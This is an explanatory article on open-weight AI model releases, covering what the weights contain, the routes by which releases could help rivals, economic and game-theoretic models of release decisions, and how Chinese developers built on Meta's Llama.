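# Open-weight model releases and strategic competition: whether releasing models accelerates rivals

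## What a developer gives away when it releases a model's weights

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model that lets anyone download its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Outsiders can use a closed model only through the servers of its developer or a partner. Meta helped popularize open-weight language models with its LLaMA family in 2023. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have since released the weights of some of their strongest systems, while OpenAI and Google publish smaller open models and keep their most capable ones closed.

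Anyone can download an open-weight model, including a competitor. Critics, most of whom have the United States and China in mind, argue that releasing weights has helped rivals catch up. Defenders respond that rivals would have caught up anyway, and that a developer gains more than it gives up when its models are used around the world. Judging between these views requires knowing what the download contains.

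### What the weights are

A language model is a very long calculation with a fixed plan, called the architecture, and a huge number of adjustable constants, called the weights. The architecture sets how many layers of computation there are and how they connect. The weights start out as random numbers, and during training an algorithm repeatedly adjusts them until the model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, well. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) reported that the company's largest model was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Seventeen months later, Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) reported a figure of over 15 trillion, and training used more than 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors.

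The only lasting product of most of that compute, the computing power used to train, test or run models, is a file. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes, or about four and a half bits per weight. The file would fit on a consumer hard drive, and anyone who copies it gets the product of the training run without paying for the run.

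A customer of a closed model gets only the model's answers to requests sent through an API, a paid interface to the hosted model. The developer sees the traffic, sets the price, and can refuse a request or close an account. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's agency for telecommunications and information policy, lists three things that change once the weights are public.

Users can alter the model, most commonly by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new data to change or improve its behaviour. They can also store the weights with fewer digits, delete some of them, or merge several models into one. Making one of these derivative models usually takes far less money and skill than training a model from scratch. Some developers of closed models also sell fine-tuning through their APIs, so users can alter those models too, though to a lesser degree.

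The developer also permanently loses control of the model. It can take the file off a website, but people who already have copies can pass them on. The French company Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central point where anyone could stop the copying. Users can also run the model on their own or rented machines, so the developer never learns what they ask it.

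Licences only weakly restrain how others use released weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points to the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited. Meta controlled access to the first LLaMA more strictly, approving researchers case by case, but the model leaked online less than two weeks after its announcement (The Verge, 8 March 2023).

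### What the download leaves out

As Özcan and colleagues note, outsiders who have a model's weights still cannot reproduce it from scratch without its training code and data, and most "open" releases include neither in full. This is why many specialists object to calling such models open source, a term that in software implies that outsiders can study and rebuild the whole program.

OpenAI's gpt-oss models show that a developer may disclose more about a model's architecture than about its training data. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) lists the number of layers, the attention scheme and the exact number of sub-networks in each layer. It describes the training data more generally, as mostly English text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. Goldman's *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (2025) described the company as keeping its most valuable intellectual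 property secret. Much of that property is know-how, some of it known only to staff and never written down, such as which data to discard, which experiments failed and how to keep a training run on thousands of processors from collapsing.

A developer that releases weights also keeps its serving capacity, the hardware that runs the model for users. The 20-billion-weight gpt-oss model needs 16 gigabytes of memory, which a good laptop has, and the larger gpt-oss model runs on one data-centre processor. Kimi K3 needs a rack of expensive hardware. Even Moonshot, its developer, could not keep up with demand and stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling the model, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. The weights of the largest models are therefore close to useless to a hobbyist. The rivals that worry governments do have data centres,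 although US export controls limit the chips that Chinese rivals can buy.

### Releases from LLaMA to Kimi K3

Six releases come up again and again in the dispute. They differ a good deal in what the developer published and on what terms.

| Model | Developer | Weights released | What came out | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | Meta (US) | 24 February 2023 | Four sizes, 7 to 65 billion weights | Non-commercial research, access case by case |
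| Llama 2 | Meta (US) | 18 July 2023 | Base and chat versions, starting code | Free for research and commercial use |
| Llama 3.1 | Meta (US) | 23 July 2024 | Three sizes, up to 405 billion weights | Meta's licence; developers may use outputs to improve other models |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek (China) | 20 January 2025 | Full model, six small distilled models, technical report | MIT licence, commercial use and distillation allowed |
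| gpt-oss | OpenAI (US) | 5 August 2025 | Two sizes, 21 and 117 billion weights | Apache 2.0 licence |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | 27 July 2026 | 2.8 trillion weights, technical report, training tools | Moonshot's licence; most cloud resellers need a separate agreement |

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 according to Fortune (2026), or on 17 July according to Scientific American, and at first customers could use it only through Moonshot. *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (Chang, 2026) dates the release of the weights to 27 July. The restriction on resellers applies above 20 million dollars of annual revenue, a threshold that almost every cloud platform already exceeds, according to the newsletter Interconnected. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release of the successor's weights in early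 November.

### Six routes from a release to a rival

A rival developer could use the model directly, fine-tune it, distil from it, copy its architecture, learn from its published methods, or use it as a research tool, but only some of these require the weights.

Direct use means running the model unmodified, in a product or to help the rival's own engineers. An API customer can do much the same as long as the developer is willing to serve it. Having the weights matters for users whom the developer would turn away or who cannot let a foreign company see their requests, and both are likely to be true of an army. Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* starts from a Reuters report that Chinese researchers, some of them affiliated with the People's Liberation Army, had used a Llama model for military purposes.

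Full fine-tuning requires the weights because it changes them. A rival that starts from someone else's finished model skips the most expensive stage of training and uses its compute on what distinguishes its product. American firms do this with Chinese models. Fortune reported that Cursor, which makes programming tools, used Moonshot's Kimi to help build its own model, Composer 2.

In distillation, a rival sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers so that it acquires some of the stronger model's abilities. This requires only API access, so keeping a model closed does not prevent it. Just Security's article mentions that the outputs of Alibaba's Qwen repeatedly identified it as Claude, the closed model of the American company Anthropic, and that OpenAI and others had begun to block access from China to limit such copying. Having the weights makes distillation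 easier because the developer can't cut off access or charge per answer. The downloader can also see the probability the model assigns to every possible next token, which carries more information than the output token alone.

Several developers now let others use their models' outputs to train other models. Meta changed its licence with Llama 3.1 to permit this, and DeepSeek (2025) allowed it even for answers that customers obtain through the API. DeepSeek showed how well this can work by fine-tuning open models from Alibaba and Meta on R1's outputs. In DeepSeek's tests, the version built on Llama, with 70 billion weights, solved 70 percent of the problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition at the first attempt, against 63.6 percent for OpenAI's closed o1-mini. A version with only 1.5 billion weights solved 28.9 percent, about three times the score of GPT-4o. These scores cover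 only one kind of task, and the small model would not have matched GPT-4o as a general assistant.

A rival can copy an architecture from a description in a paper. Releasing the weights reveals the architecture even without a paper, since nobody can run the model without knowing how its layers fit together. According to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), many Chinese laboratories at first built on both Llama's weights and its architecture, though the country's best models did not depend on American-trained ones for long.

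A developer can publish its training methods without releasing a model's weights, and vice versa. Moonshot released both together. In a statement carried by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 in *Kimi K3开放日* ("Kimi K3 open day"), it announced the technical report and three pieces of training infrastructure along with the weights, and said it hoped they would help others train their next models. Moonshot credits a set of new techniques, some of them in that package, with getting about 2.5 times as much capability from each unit of compute as before. If the figure holds for other laboratories, a competent competitor might find the report more valuable than the model. Any help that a rival could have gotten from a paper alone does not count as an effect of releasing the weights.

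The last route, use as a research tool, is the one Meta emphasised in 2023. Testing a new idea on an existing model takes far less computing power than training one for the purpose. A laboratory can try out a fine-tuning method or examine the released model's internal calculations, then apply what it learned to its own model, which contains none of the borrowed weights. Most such work requires the weights. This route is hard to measure because the research leaves few traces in the finished product, but there was clearly demand for access. Meta (2023) counted more than 100,000 requests for the first LLaMA in under five months.

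### What it means to accelerate a rival

A release accelerates a rival if the rival reaches a given capability earlier than it would have without the release. This is difficult to show because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Evidence that a Chinese laboratory used Llama, for example, does not show that Llama made it faster, because the laboratory might have used another open model or trained its own a month later.

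NTIA centered its assessment of open weights on a similar comparison. It considered "marginal" risks and benefits, meaning those that open weights add beyond closed models, other technologies and existing open models. The agency was not mainly concerned with rivals' speed, but the same test applies there. A release should be judged only by what it adds to the models a rival could already download, so a fifth strong open model may matter hardly at all even if the first mattered a great deal.

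A rival that downloads a model has its abilities that same day. But this is little indication of when the rival will be able to build a better model, and competition at the frontier, meaning among the most capable models available at a given date, depends on the next model.

Then there is the difference between absolute and relative acceleration. Suppose that without a release the developer would reach some future level of capability in month 24 and its rival in month 36. The capability gap, the distance by which one side trails the other, is twelve months. Now the developer releases its current model and the rival arrives in month 32. In absolute terms the release has accelerated the rival by four months. But outsiders have meanwhile found faults in the model and written tools for it, and suppose that this brings the developer to the same level in month 21. The gap is now eleven months.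 Had the developer gained six months instead of three, the gap would have grown to fourteen, with the rival still four months faster than before. In general:

reduction in the gap = months the rival gains − months the releaser gains

A developer that cares about its lead should compare the rival's gain from a release with its own. Someone who fears what the rival will do with a certain capability, regardless of who else has it, should consider only the rival's gain.

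A developer's competitive position also depends on more than its technical lead. Even as that lead shrinks, the developer may profit from diffusion, the spread of a technology into use across firms, sectors and countries. It may sell a complement, a product that sells better when another becomes cheap, as chips and cloud services do when models are free.

Finally, a "rival" can be a firm or a state, and a release that helps one may not help the other. When a small American developer builds on a model that Meta released, Meta has helped a competitor, but the United States has lost nothing to China. When Moonshot's models help Cursor, a Chinese company has strengthened an American one. A state can also benefit even if none of its firms catch up, because a model well behind the frontier may be good enough for a military office.

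### The two positions

Michael McCaul, who chaired the US House Foreign Affairs Committee, made the critics' case after the Reuters report on Llama. He said the ENFORCE Act, a bill that could in effect have barred American developers from releasing weights, was needed to "keep American AI out of China's hands". On this view, an open release gives a strategic competitor for free what export controls on chips are meant to deny it.

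Kyle Chan, who studies China's technology policy at the Brookings Institution, defends open-weight releases. "I think it's a mistake to give up on open weight," he told Scientific American. He argues that a release helps a developer short of hardware because outside companies will host the model on their own, and that the leading American laboratories risk losing ground if Chinese models are the easiest to adopt worldwide. According to Just Security's article, China's use of a Llama model from early 2023 was no great threat because China already had models of its own as good as the American open ones.

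McCaul and Chan are partly answering different questions. McCaul is concerned with what a rival state obtains, and Chan with who ends up ahead. A release could give China's army something useful and still leave American developers better placed than if they had kept the model to themselves. The two concerns conflict over policy, because a ban on releases would prevent the rival's gains but also give up any advantage that releases bring American developers. Whether a ban is worthwhile depends on how much the rival would have lacked without the release, and for how long.

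## Economic and game-theoretic models of release

Several researchers have built mathematical models of what a release changes and for whom. Most of their inputs are illustrative, so the models can't be used to estimate how many months China gained from Llama. But they do show which quantities the answer depends on, and that some arguments that seem sound in words hold only under conditions people rarely state.

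### What a release adds for someone with other options

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) considers a laboratory that already has a model useful for both attack and defence, such as one that finds security holes in software. If the laboratory withholds the weights, outsiders look for a substitute. They might build one, steal or distil the original, buy access through a middleman, or wait for another developer to release something as good.

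Nobody knows in advance how long this takes, so Commey treats the wait as random, with the same chance of success in every week that passes. Its only parameter is the rate λ, in successes per year, and the average wait is 1/λ years. Rates for separate routes add up: an actor with a rate of, say, 0.5 for theft and 0.45 for independent development has a combined rate of 0.95. By time t, the actor has found a substitute with probability

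1 − e^(−λt)

A release raises that probability to one immediately. It makes a difference only if the actor would otherwise still have been searching, which has probability e^(−λt). If the capability is worth q to the actor, then

expected capability added by release at time t = q × e^(−λt)

In Commey's baseline, sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, find a substitute for the model at a rate of 0.95 a year, an average wait of about 1.05 years. Defenders, the many maintainers and organisations that would use the model to fix software, find one at a rate of 0.70 a year, an average wait of 1.43 years. One year after release, the gain from it is 0.39q for the adversaries and 0.50q for the defenders. The adversaries gain less because they were more likely to have found a substitute by then.

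In Commey's model, withholding a model gives well-resourced adversaries an advantage exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do. Commey measures the advantage in years of access, with later years counting for less. At the baseline rates and the paper's discount rate of 0.35, adversaries get about 2.09 discounted years and defenders 1.90, so withholding the model puts adversaries ahead by roughly two discounted months.

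The result depends on how quickly each side finds substitutes and how much it values the capability. If adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at a rate of 1.5, release adds 0.82q for the adversary after a year and 0.22q for the defender. A faster adversary can still gain more than the defender if it values the capability more. In Commey's example, the adversary finds substitutes four times as fast as the defender but values the capability five times as highly, and it gains slightly more after a year.

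### When withholding is still the better choice

Finding that an adversary gains little from a release doesn't settle whether to release. Commey adds a third group, opportunistic attackers, who have neither the money nor the skill to find a substitute, so their rate is close to zero and release gives them nearly the full q. Commey also applies a one-time penalty to open releases because nobody can recall the copies.

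With these downsides included, and all else equal, the case for release is always stronger when sophisticated adversaries find substitutes faster. In a simplified version of the analysis, there can be a threshold rate above which release is better and below which withholding is. But there is no threshold if opportunistic misuse or the irreversible loss is large enough to make withholding better at any rate, or if the ordinary benefits of access are large enough to make release better at any rate.

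In the extreme case, where an adversary already has an adequate substitute, withholding a model does not hinder that adversary and may deprive defenders of a useful tool. Withholding can then be justified only by the misuse by others and the irreversible losses it prevents. This is a formal version of the claim that an American release did China little good because China had equally good models of its own. The argument holds if China's models were equally good, but it applies only to China.

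A laboratory can also give the model to selected defenders before everyone else. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game in which the laboratory commits to a release schedule and attackers and defenders then respond. Giving both sides the model at once can trap the defender in a race where it must work hard just to maintain its position, while releasing it early to the defender alone provides a protective head start. Commey shows that this head start can easily bring no benefit, because defenders gain only if they put protection in place before the adversary finds a substitute. At the baseline rates, they manage this within a one-year window about 70 percent of the time. With slow defenders (a rate of 0.5) and fast adversaries (a rate of 4), they manage it 11 percent of the time, and extending the window indefinitely barely improves their chances.

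In Commey's baseline, early access for defenders followed by public release narrowly beats immediate release with safeguards, and both beat keeping the model closed. Across 2,048 other combinations of inputs, immediate release with safeguards was best in 44 percent, early access for defenders in 31 percent, closed access in 18 percent and release with minimal restrictions in 7 percent. These percentages are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities that each policy is best. They also depend on the ranges chosen for the inputs, so someone can get a particular answer by choosing the ranges. When Commey widened them, closed access rose to 32 percent, almost level with immediate release with safeguards at 33 percent.

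### Putting a rival developer into the formula

Commey models adversaries and defenders, not competing firms, so applying the formula to a rival laboratory goes beyond the paper, but the arithmetic still works. A rival that would need six months on average to match the released model has a rate of 2 a year. For that rival, the release has added 0.61q after three months but only 0.14q after a year, because by then the rival would probably have had an equivalent anyway. Measured lags between open and closed models could provide a rough rate, though Commey warns that a lag between release dates is not the time a particular actor needs.

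Adding up the gain over all future dates gives the average time saved. This is the full six months if the rival can use the model on the day it comes out, but the rival may need time to install and adapt it. Commey allows for this delay and notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, for Kimi K3. If the rival needed three months to start using the model, the average saving would drop to about 3.6 months, because in many cases it would have found a substitute before then.

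This analysis covers only the capability of the released model. The formula has no term for whether the release helps the rival build its next model sooner, or by how much.

### When a developer in a race would open its model

Commey mostly asks what would be best for society. In *Why Open Source?*, Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026) instead ask when a developer that only wants to win would choose to open its model.

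In their game, each team starts at some level of scientific progress. A team that opens its model gains from the community, through bug fixes, extensions and easier recruitment. Every rival also gains something from the release. The race is winner-takes-all, so a team cares only about its distance from the best of the others:

payoff = own progress − progress of the best rival

A team therefore releases its model openly if its own gain is larger than the resulting rise in the best rival's progress. The same comparison determines whether a release narrows a gap, except that here only the best rival counts.

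Suppose three laboratories have progress of 10, 8 and 4. If the last one opens its model, it gains 2, the second laboratory gains 1.5 and the leader gains 0.5. The last laboratory's distance from the leader falls from 6 to 4.5, so it should open. Opening also accelerates the second laboratory considerably, but this doesn't hurt the last one because the second laboratory is still behind the leader. If the leader opens its model instead, it gains 1 and the second laboratory gains 2. This shrinks the leader's advantage from 2 to 1, so it should keep its model closed.

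Mladenovic and colleagues conclude that laggards generally have more reason than leaders to open their work. A weak team's work contains little that the leaders lack, while the team can gain from outside contributions and a better reputation. On this account, releasing a model is a way for a laboratory well behind the frontier to catch up.

There is some evidence for the pattern. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) compares major releases on a common benchmark. When a new model scored 10 points (out of 100) further above the best existing open model, its developer was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to release it openly. This is a correlation, and developers of strong models may keep them closed simply because they can charge more for them. The paper also offers an economic model in which a firm weighs faster technological growth against immediate revenue. In it, small firms with few applications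 for the technology prefer to stay closed because they need the money. Mladenovic and colleagues leave revenue out of their model, so its laggards never have to stay closed to earn money.

They also ask when racing produces the most total progress, and their answer looks wrong. They state that a stable outcome maximizes total progress under essentially the same condition that makes each team's choice sensible for itself. But if each of two teams would gain 1 by opening its model and give its rival 2, both stay closed, because opening would worsen a team's relative position. If both opened, total progress would be higher by 6. Their own definitions therefore imply the usual worry about races, that teams may withhold models that would have helped everyone.

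The paper also shows that if teams can only be fully open or fully closed, it is computationally hard in general to determine whether any stable outcome exists apart from everyone staying closed, though it is feasible for a handful of teams. If teams can open partially, for instance by releasing weights but not training data, a stable outcome always exists.

A more serious limitation is that the game adds gains together. If one release saves a rival two months, five similar releases save it ten, though in reality the fifth would mostly duplicate the other four. The game therefore probably overstates how much a release helps rivals in a market already full of strong open models. The same error affects the releaser's own gain, since volunteers have limited time and can work on someone else's model. Teams in the game also know in advance exactly how much each release would benefit everyone.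 Mladenovic and colleagues list both simplifications as topics for future work.

### Openness and the fight for customers

Even if a release doesn't make a rival more capable, it can help the rival by making it easier for customers to switch. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a two-period model to analyse this in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*. In the first period, an established developer sets a usage fee and a level of openness for its model, and another company, the deployer, builds an application on it. In the second, a new developer arrives with a competing model, and the deployer decides whether to switch.

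Openness lowers the deployer's cost of adapting the established model, so the deployer uses it more and pays more in fees. But published tools, configurations and architectural details also make the newcomer's model easier to adopt later. Experience with the established model discourages switching, because the deployer learns its quirks and, in the basic version, none of that knowledge carries over to another model. The deployer stays with the established model if this experience is worth at least as much as the help that openness gives the newcomer.

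The developer's best choice depends on how strong the learning is, and Xu and colleagues distinguish three strategies:

| Strategy | Learning from use | Initial fee | Initial openness | Customer later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | Weak | High | Full | Switches |
| Defend | Moderate | High | Restricted | Stays |
| Dominate | Strong | Low | Greater than under Defend | Stays |

Openness therefore falls and then rises as learning gets stronger. In the paper's main numerical illustration, where openness ranges from 0 to 1.5, the formulas imply that a developer that expects to lose the customer picks the maximum. Once learning is strong enough to make the customer worth keeping, the developer cuts openness to about 0.32. Openness then rises gradually to 0.42 and jumps to 1.14 when the developer switches to a low fee. A very open release might therefore come from a company that has given up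 on keeping its customers or from one that is confident of keeping them, and the fee is a better clue to which it is than the openness.

The same logic can make a legal requirement to be fully open backfire. A developer that was charging little to build loyalty can no longer keep the customer, so it raises its fee while it still can. In the illustration, the requirement lowers total welfare only when learning is very close to the upper limit the analysis allows. At slightly lower values the requirement is beneficial, because the newcomer's model becomes so much easier to adapt. The trap can also disappear if the deployer's experience is partly useful with other models. Similarly, a small subsidy to deployers can lead the developer to raise its fee by more than the subsidy and become less open.

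Xu and colleagues hold the quality of both models fixed, which is the main drawback of their analysis for judging whether releases accelerate rivals. They also leave out the newcomer's development costs, and in the basic version the newcomer's model arrives on schedule whatever the established developer does. Under these assumptions, a release cannot speed up anyone's research, though it can lose its developer a customer.

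### Giving the model away to sell something else

Besides gaining outside help or wider use of its model, a developer that releases the model openly may earn money on a different product. Evans (2011) explains that businesses often give a product away because doing so raises their total profit from it and a companion product. The companion may be a complement, a premium version of the free product, or access to the free product's users, sold to a second group of customers such as advertisers.

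*One-Way Essential Complements* (Chen and Nalebuff, 2006) works out when a price of zero is best. It considers two goods, one of which is useless without the other, such as a media player that needs an operating system. To apply the result to AI, suppose one company owns the only cloud service on which a certain model runs. Customers value the cloud service at 0 to 100 dollars a month and the model at 0 to 40 dollars, and the two values are evenly spread and independent of each other. Supplying either product to one more customer costs the company nothing.

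Without the model, the company should charge 50 dollars for its cloud service. Half the customers buy, and it earns 25 dollars per potential customer. If it gives the model away, it can raise the cloud price to 60 dollars and sell to 60 percent of customers, earning 36 dollars per potential customer. If it instead charges 50 dollars for the cloud service and 10 for the model, it earns 35.50. Customers who want both still pay 60 dollars, but some who care little about the model skip it and pay only 50 for a cloud service they would have bought at 60.

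Giving the model away stops being optimal when customers value it highly compared with the complement. In Chen and Nalebuff's setting, this happens when the most any customer would pay for the model exceeds two thirds of the most any would pay for the complement. If some customers would pay up to 100 dollars for the model, the company should charge about 17 dollars for it and 67 for the cloud. It would lose only about 20 cents per potential customer by giving the model away instead.

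Chen and Nalebuff show that a company selling both goods should never price the second one below what it costs to supply. Copying weights costs almost nothing, but running a large model for millions of people is expensive. The theory therefore supports free downloads much better than free use on the developer's own servers.

The most doubtful assumption for AI is the monopoly. Open weights run on anybody's cloud, so a developer that releases them raises demand for its competitors' services too. In the example, the free model raised cloud profits by 11 dollars per potential customer. A developer with a fifth of the cloud business would get at most 2.20 dollars of that, and probably less, because competing clouds would undercut each other. If it sold the model separately for about 18 dollars, it could earn just under 6 dollars per potential customer, so it should keep the model closed. A licence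 can recover some of the lost profit, as Moonshot attempts with its terms for cloud resellers. Otherwise, releasing open weights suits companies with a large share of some complement, such as chips, cloud services or advertising.

Complements explain why a company might reasonably accept helping its competitors, but they don't slow the rival, and the company's profit can conflict with its country's interest. Commey notes that a release can be good for the developer but more open than is good for society, for instance when it destroys the market for a competitor's product while misuse harms third parties. A developer can also be too restrictive, because it earns money from controlling access whether or not the control makes anyone safer.

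### How well the assumptions hold up

Commey assumes that each actor searches for a substitute independently, but the searches are often linked, because a strong open model from a third developer reaches adversaries and defenders on the same day. The formula q × e^(−λt) still holds, since it depends only on each actor's own waiting time, but the link changes how often one side has the capability while the other doesn't. With independent searches at the baseline rates, there is about a 30 percent chance after a year that adversaries have a substitute and defenders don't. If a shared release, arriving at a rate of 0.5 a year, accounts for part of both rates, that chance falls to 18 percent, and withholding affects the two sides less unevenly than Commey's baseline suggests.

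The constant chance of success is also a poor description of a research project, because it implies that a laboratory five months into a six-month effort is no closer to finishing than on the day it started. If the rival needed exactly six months, a release would add the full q at three months and nothing after a year, instead of 0.61q and 0.14q. The average time saved would be the same, so that figure depends less on the assumption than the value at any one date does.

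Assuming that an actor either has or lacks an "adequate substitute" simplifies the mathematics, but such clear cases are hard to find in practice. Commey points out that one model may replace another for finding software flaws but not for carrying out an intrusion. For a rival developer, too, adequacy depends on the purpose. An older model may be good enough to serve customers in a cheap product but useless for generating training data for a frontier system. If the rival already has something four fifths as useful, the release adds at most a fifth of q at any date. Using the single number q can obscure most of the disagreement between people who think a release was important and those who think it was trivial.

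The pace of research can also change. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader and a follower in AI development and distinguishes calendar lag from catch-up time. Calendar lag is the time since the leader was where the follower is now, and catch-up time is how long the leader could stop work and still be ahead. If the follower works at half the leader's speed, a calendar lag of six months means a catch-up time of a year. Someone who used the calendar lag would get a rate of 2 and conclude that release adds 0.14q after a year, whereas the catch-up time gives a rate of 1 and 0.37q. If the follower is speeding up, the calendar lag instead overstates what release adds. The model also lets knowledge flow from leader to follower and stops the flow if the follower overtakes. This is sensible, since copying can bring a rival level with the leader but not put it ahead.

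When progress is fast, the models a developer gives away lose value quickly. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked weekly sales of model versions on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to many developers' models. A frontier version lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks and 96 percent within a year, and newer versions from rivals took about four fifths of what it lost. The capability a developer carries over into its next versions lost value much more slowly, at roughly 40 to 50 percent a year. OpenRouter's customers switch unusually easily, so these rates are probably on the high side for large companies. Still, they suggest that a developer gives up little revenue by releasing the weights of a year-old model, as long as it keeps the know-how.

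The formal work is weakest on how rivals respond to a release. In Commey's model, actors choose how hard to look for a substitute, but one actor's effort never affects another's. A laboratory that can download a model has no reason to keep trying to replicate it. It might put the freed computing power into a better model, and then the formula understates the acceleration. Or it might come to depend on others' releases and never learn to train frontier models.

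An open release can also change how much closed competitors gain from upgrading their models. *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?*, a forum post, assumes that a closed developer can charge only for its advantage over the best free model. Suppose the free model is worth 6, the company's current model 10, and a possible upgrade 16. Upgrading raises the company's revenue from 4 to 10, a gain of 6. If someone releases a free model worth 12, the current model earns nothing and the upgrade earns 4, so the gain from upgrading falls to 4. If the new free model were worth only 9, the gain would still be 6. In this account, open releases slow the race only when they are better than the models closed companies already sell.

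Zhang and colleagues estimate that a firm whose rivals keep pace with it does better to jump ahead or drop back than to stay level. In economic theory, a firm that falls behind may invest either more or less. Governments also have motives beyond revenue. A government that had considered the frontier unreachable might spend far more on AI after a release brought its researchers close to it, even as the same release made private investment less attractive.

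## What Chinese developers took from Llama

Chinese developers have used Meta's Llama models in two ways. Some downloaded the weights and trained them further, so they benefited from the compute Meta had already used. Others, including the makers of several of China's best-known models, copied the architecture and trained their own weights, so they had to pay for nearly all of that compute again. Newspapers and politicians often call both "building on Llama".

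### Same architecture, different weights

A developer that continues training another company's model starts with one that can already write, summarise and answer questions, while a developer that adopts only the architecture starts with random weights. Yi-34B, which the Beijing company 01.AI released in November 2023, closely follows Llama's design and has a vocabulary of 64,000 tokens. Before training, its random weights would have given each token roughly a one in 64,000 chance of coming next.

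01.AI trained Yi-34B on 3.1 trillion tokens. The largest of Meta's first LLaMA models had 65 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens, so Yi-34B took about 16 percent more compute than that model. A company that had started from Meta's weights would have had little reason to use so much.

The architecture itself was hardly a secret. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that trains open models, traced the features that distinguish Llama 2 from the original Transformer, the design Google researchers published in 2017 and nearly all language models still use. Meta invented none of them:

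- SwiGLU, a function inside each layer that slightly improves quality, came from Google in 2020.
- Rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which let the model keep track of where tokens stand relative to one another, came from the Chinese company Zhuiyi Technology in 2021.
- Pre-normalisation, which rescales the numbers before each block of a layer and makes training steadier, came from several groups, one of them a collaboration between Chinese academics and Microsoft's research laboratory in Asia.
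- Grouped-query attention, which makes a model cheaper to run, came from Google in 2023.

So when a Chinese laboratory copied Llama's architecture, part of what it copied was Chinese.

### What the developers credit to Llama

Alibaba's Qwen team acknowledged most directly what it took from Llama. In *Qwen Technical Report*, Bai, Bai and colleagues (2023) write that they "adopted the recent open-source approach of training large language models, LLaMA". Several of the modifications they list, including RoPE and SwiGLU, were already in LLaMA. The clearest departure is a set of extra constants in the attention layers, which draw on other words in the text. Alibaba assembled its own dataset of up to 3 trillion tokens, much of it in Chinese and English. It also borrowed from a closed developer, starting with the vocabulary OpenAI had published for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and adding Chinese characters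 and words.

01.AI's technical report, *Yi* (2024), describes the model's code as "based on LLaMA's implementation". 01.AI made modest changes, using grouped-query attention at both model sizes, where Llama 2 had it only in the largest, and adjusting RoPE to handle long documents. It attributes the model's performance mainly to its data. It found that Chinese web pages contained an unusually high share of pornography and gambling, which was hard to remove with ordinary filters, so it trained additional filters to score quality, safety and coherence. For fine-tuning, its engineers checked fewer than 10,000 examples by hand, an approach they liken to that of LIMA, a paper led by Meta researchers. The RoPE adjustment also came from a Meta paper, and 01.AI could have taken both methods from the papers alone.

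DeepSeek released its first general language model, DeepSeek LLM, on 29 November 2023. Its technical report describes the design as largely following LLaMA's, but with a different schedule for how much each training step changes the weights. DeepSeek trained the model from scratch on 2 trillion tokens.

*Baichuan 2* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the Beijing start-up Baichuan, gives the "prevailing Transformer", not Llama, as its models' starting point, though many of their components match Llama's. It praises Meta's decision to publish, saying that LLaMA "significantly benefited the LLM research community" and that open models "have accelerated research and advances in the field". Critics of open releases could cite this as evidence from a Chinese developer, but the examples that follow are Alpaca and Vicuna, two fine-tuned versions of LLaMA made by American university researchers,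 and the passage also credits four other open model families.

Developers have reasons to play down what they borrowed, but outsiders can check some of it. Yi-34B's layers are 7,168 numbers wide, a width no Llama model of the time had, so Meta's weights would not have fitted. Baichuan released copies of its models from various stages of training, beginning at 200 billion tokens, so anyone can examine how they developed. The evidence that Qwen didn't reuse Meta's weights is weaker. Its two larger models have layers as wide as those of LLaMA's two smallest, so their dimensions don't rule out reuse. But Qwen's vocabulary is almost five times as large as LLaMA's, and it scores far higher in Chinese.

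| Model | Date | Taken from Llama | Added by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luotuo | 2023 | Weights | Fine-tuning in Chinese |
| Qwen | September 2023 | Architecture, training approach | Up to 3 trillion tokens |
| Baichuan 2 | September 2023 | Many of the same components | 2.6 trillion tokens |
| Yi | November 2023 | Architecture, code | 3.1 trillion tokens |
| DeepSeek LLM | November 2023 | Architecture | 2 trillion tokens |
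| ChatBIT | June 2024 | Weights | 100,000 military dialogues |

The table doesn't include Llama's outputs. Until July 2024, Meta's licence barred developers from using them to improve other language models, and stronger closed models were better sources of training data anyway.

### What the weights were worth in Chinese

Luotuo, whose name means "camel", is typical of the models that did take the weights. Cheng Li, a researcher at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, describes it on his GitHub page as a Chinese fine-tuned LLaMA that he made with colleagues at SenseTime and Central China Normal University. Chinese-Alpaca-Plus was a more ambitious attempt to adapt LLaMA to Chinese, and Baichuan included it in a comparison of models with about 13 billion weights. The scores are percentages on exam questions in Chinese (C-Eval), exam questions in English (MMLU) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

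| Model | C-Eval | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 28.5 | 46.3 | 20.6 |
| Llama 2 | 35.8 | 55.1 | 28.9 |
| Chinese-Alpaca-Plus (LLaMA's weights) | 38.8 | 43.9 | 12.0 |
| Baichuan 1 (own weights) | 52.4 | 51.6 | 26.8 |
| Baichuan 2 (own weights) | 58.1 | 59.2 | 52.8 |

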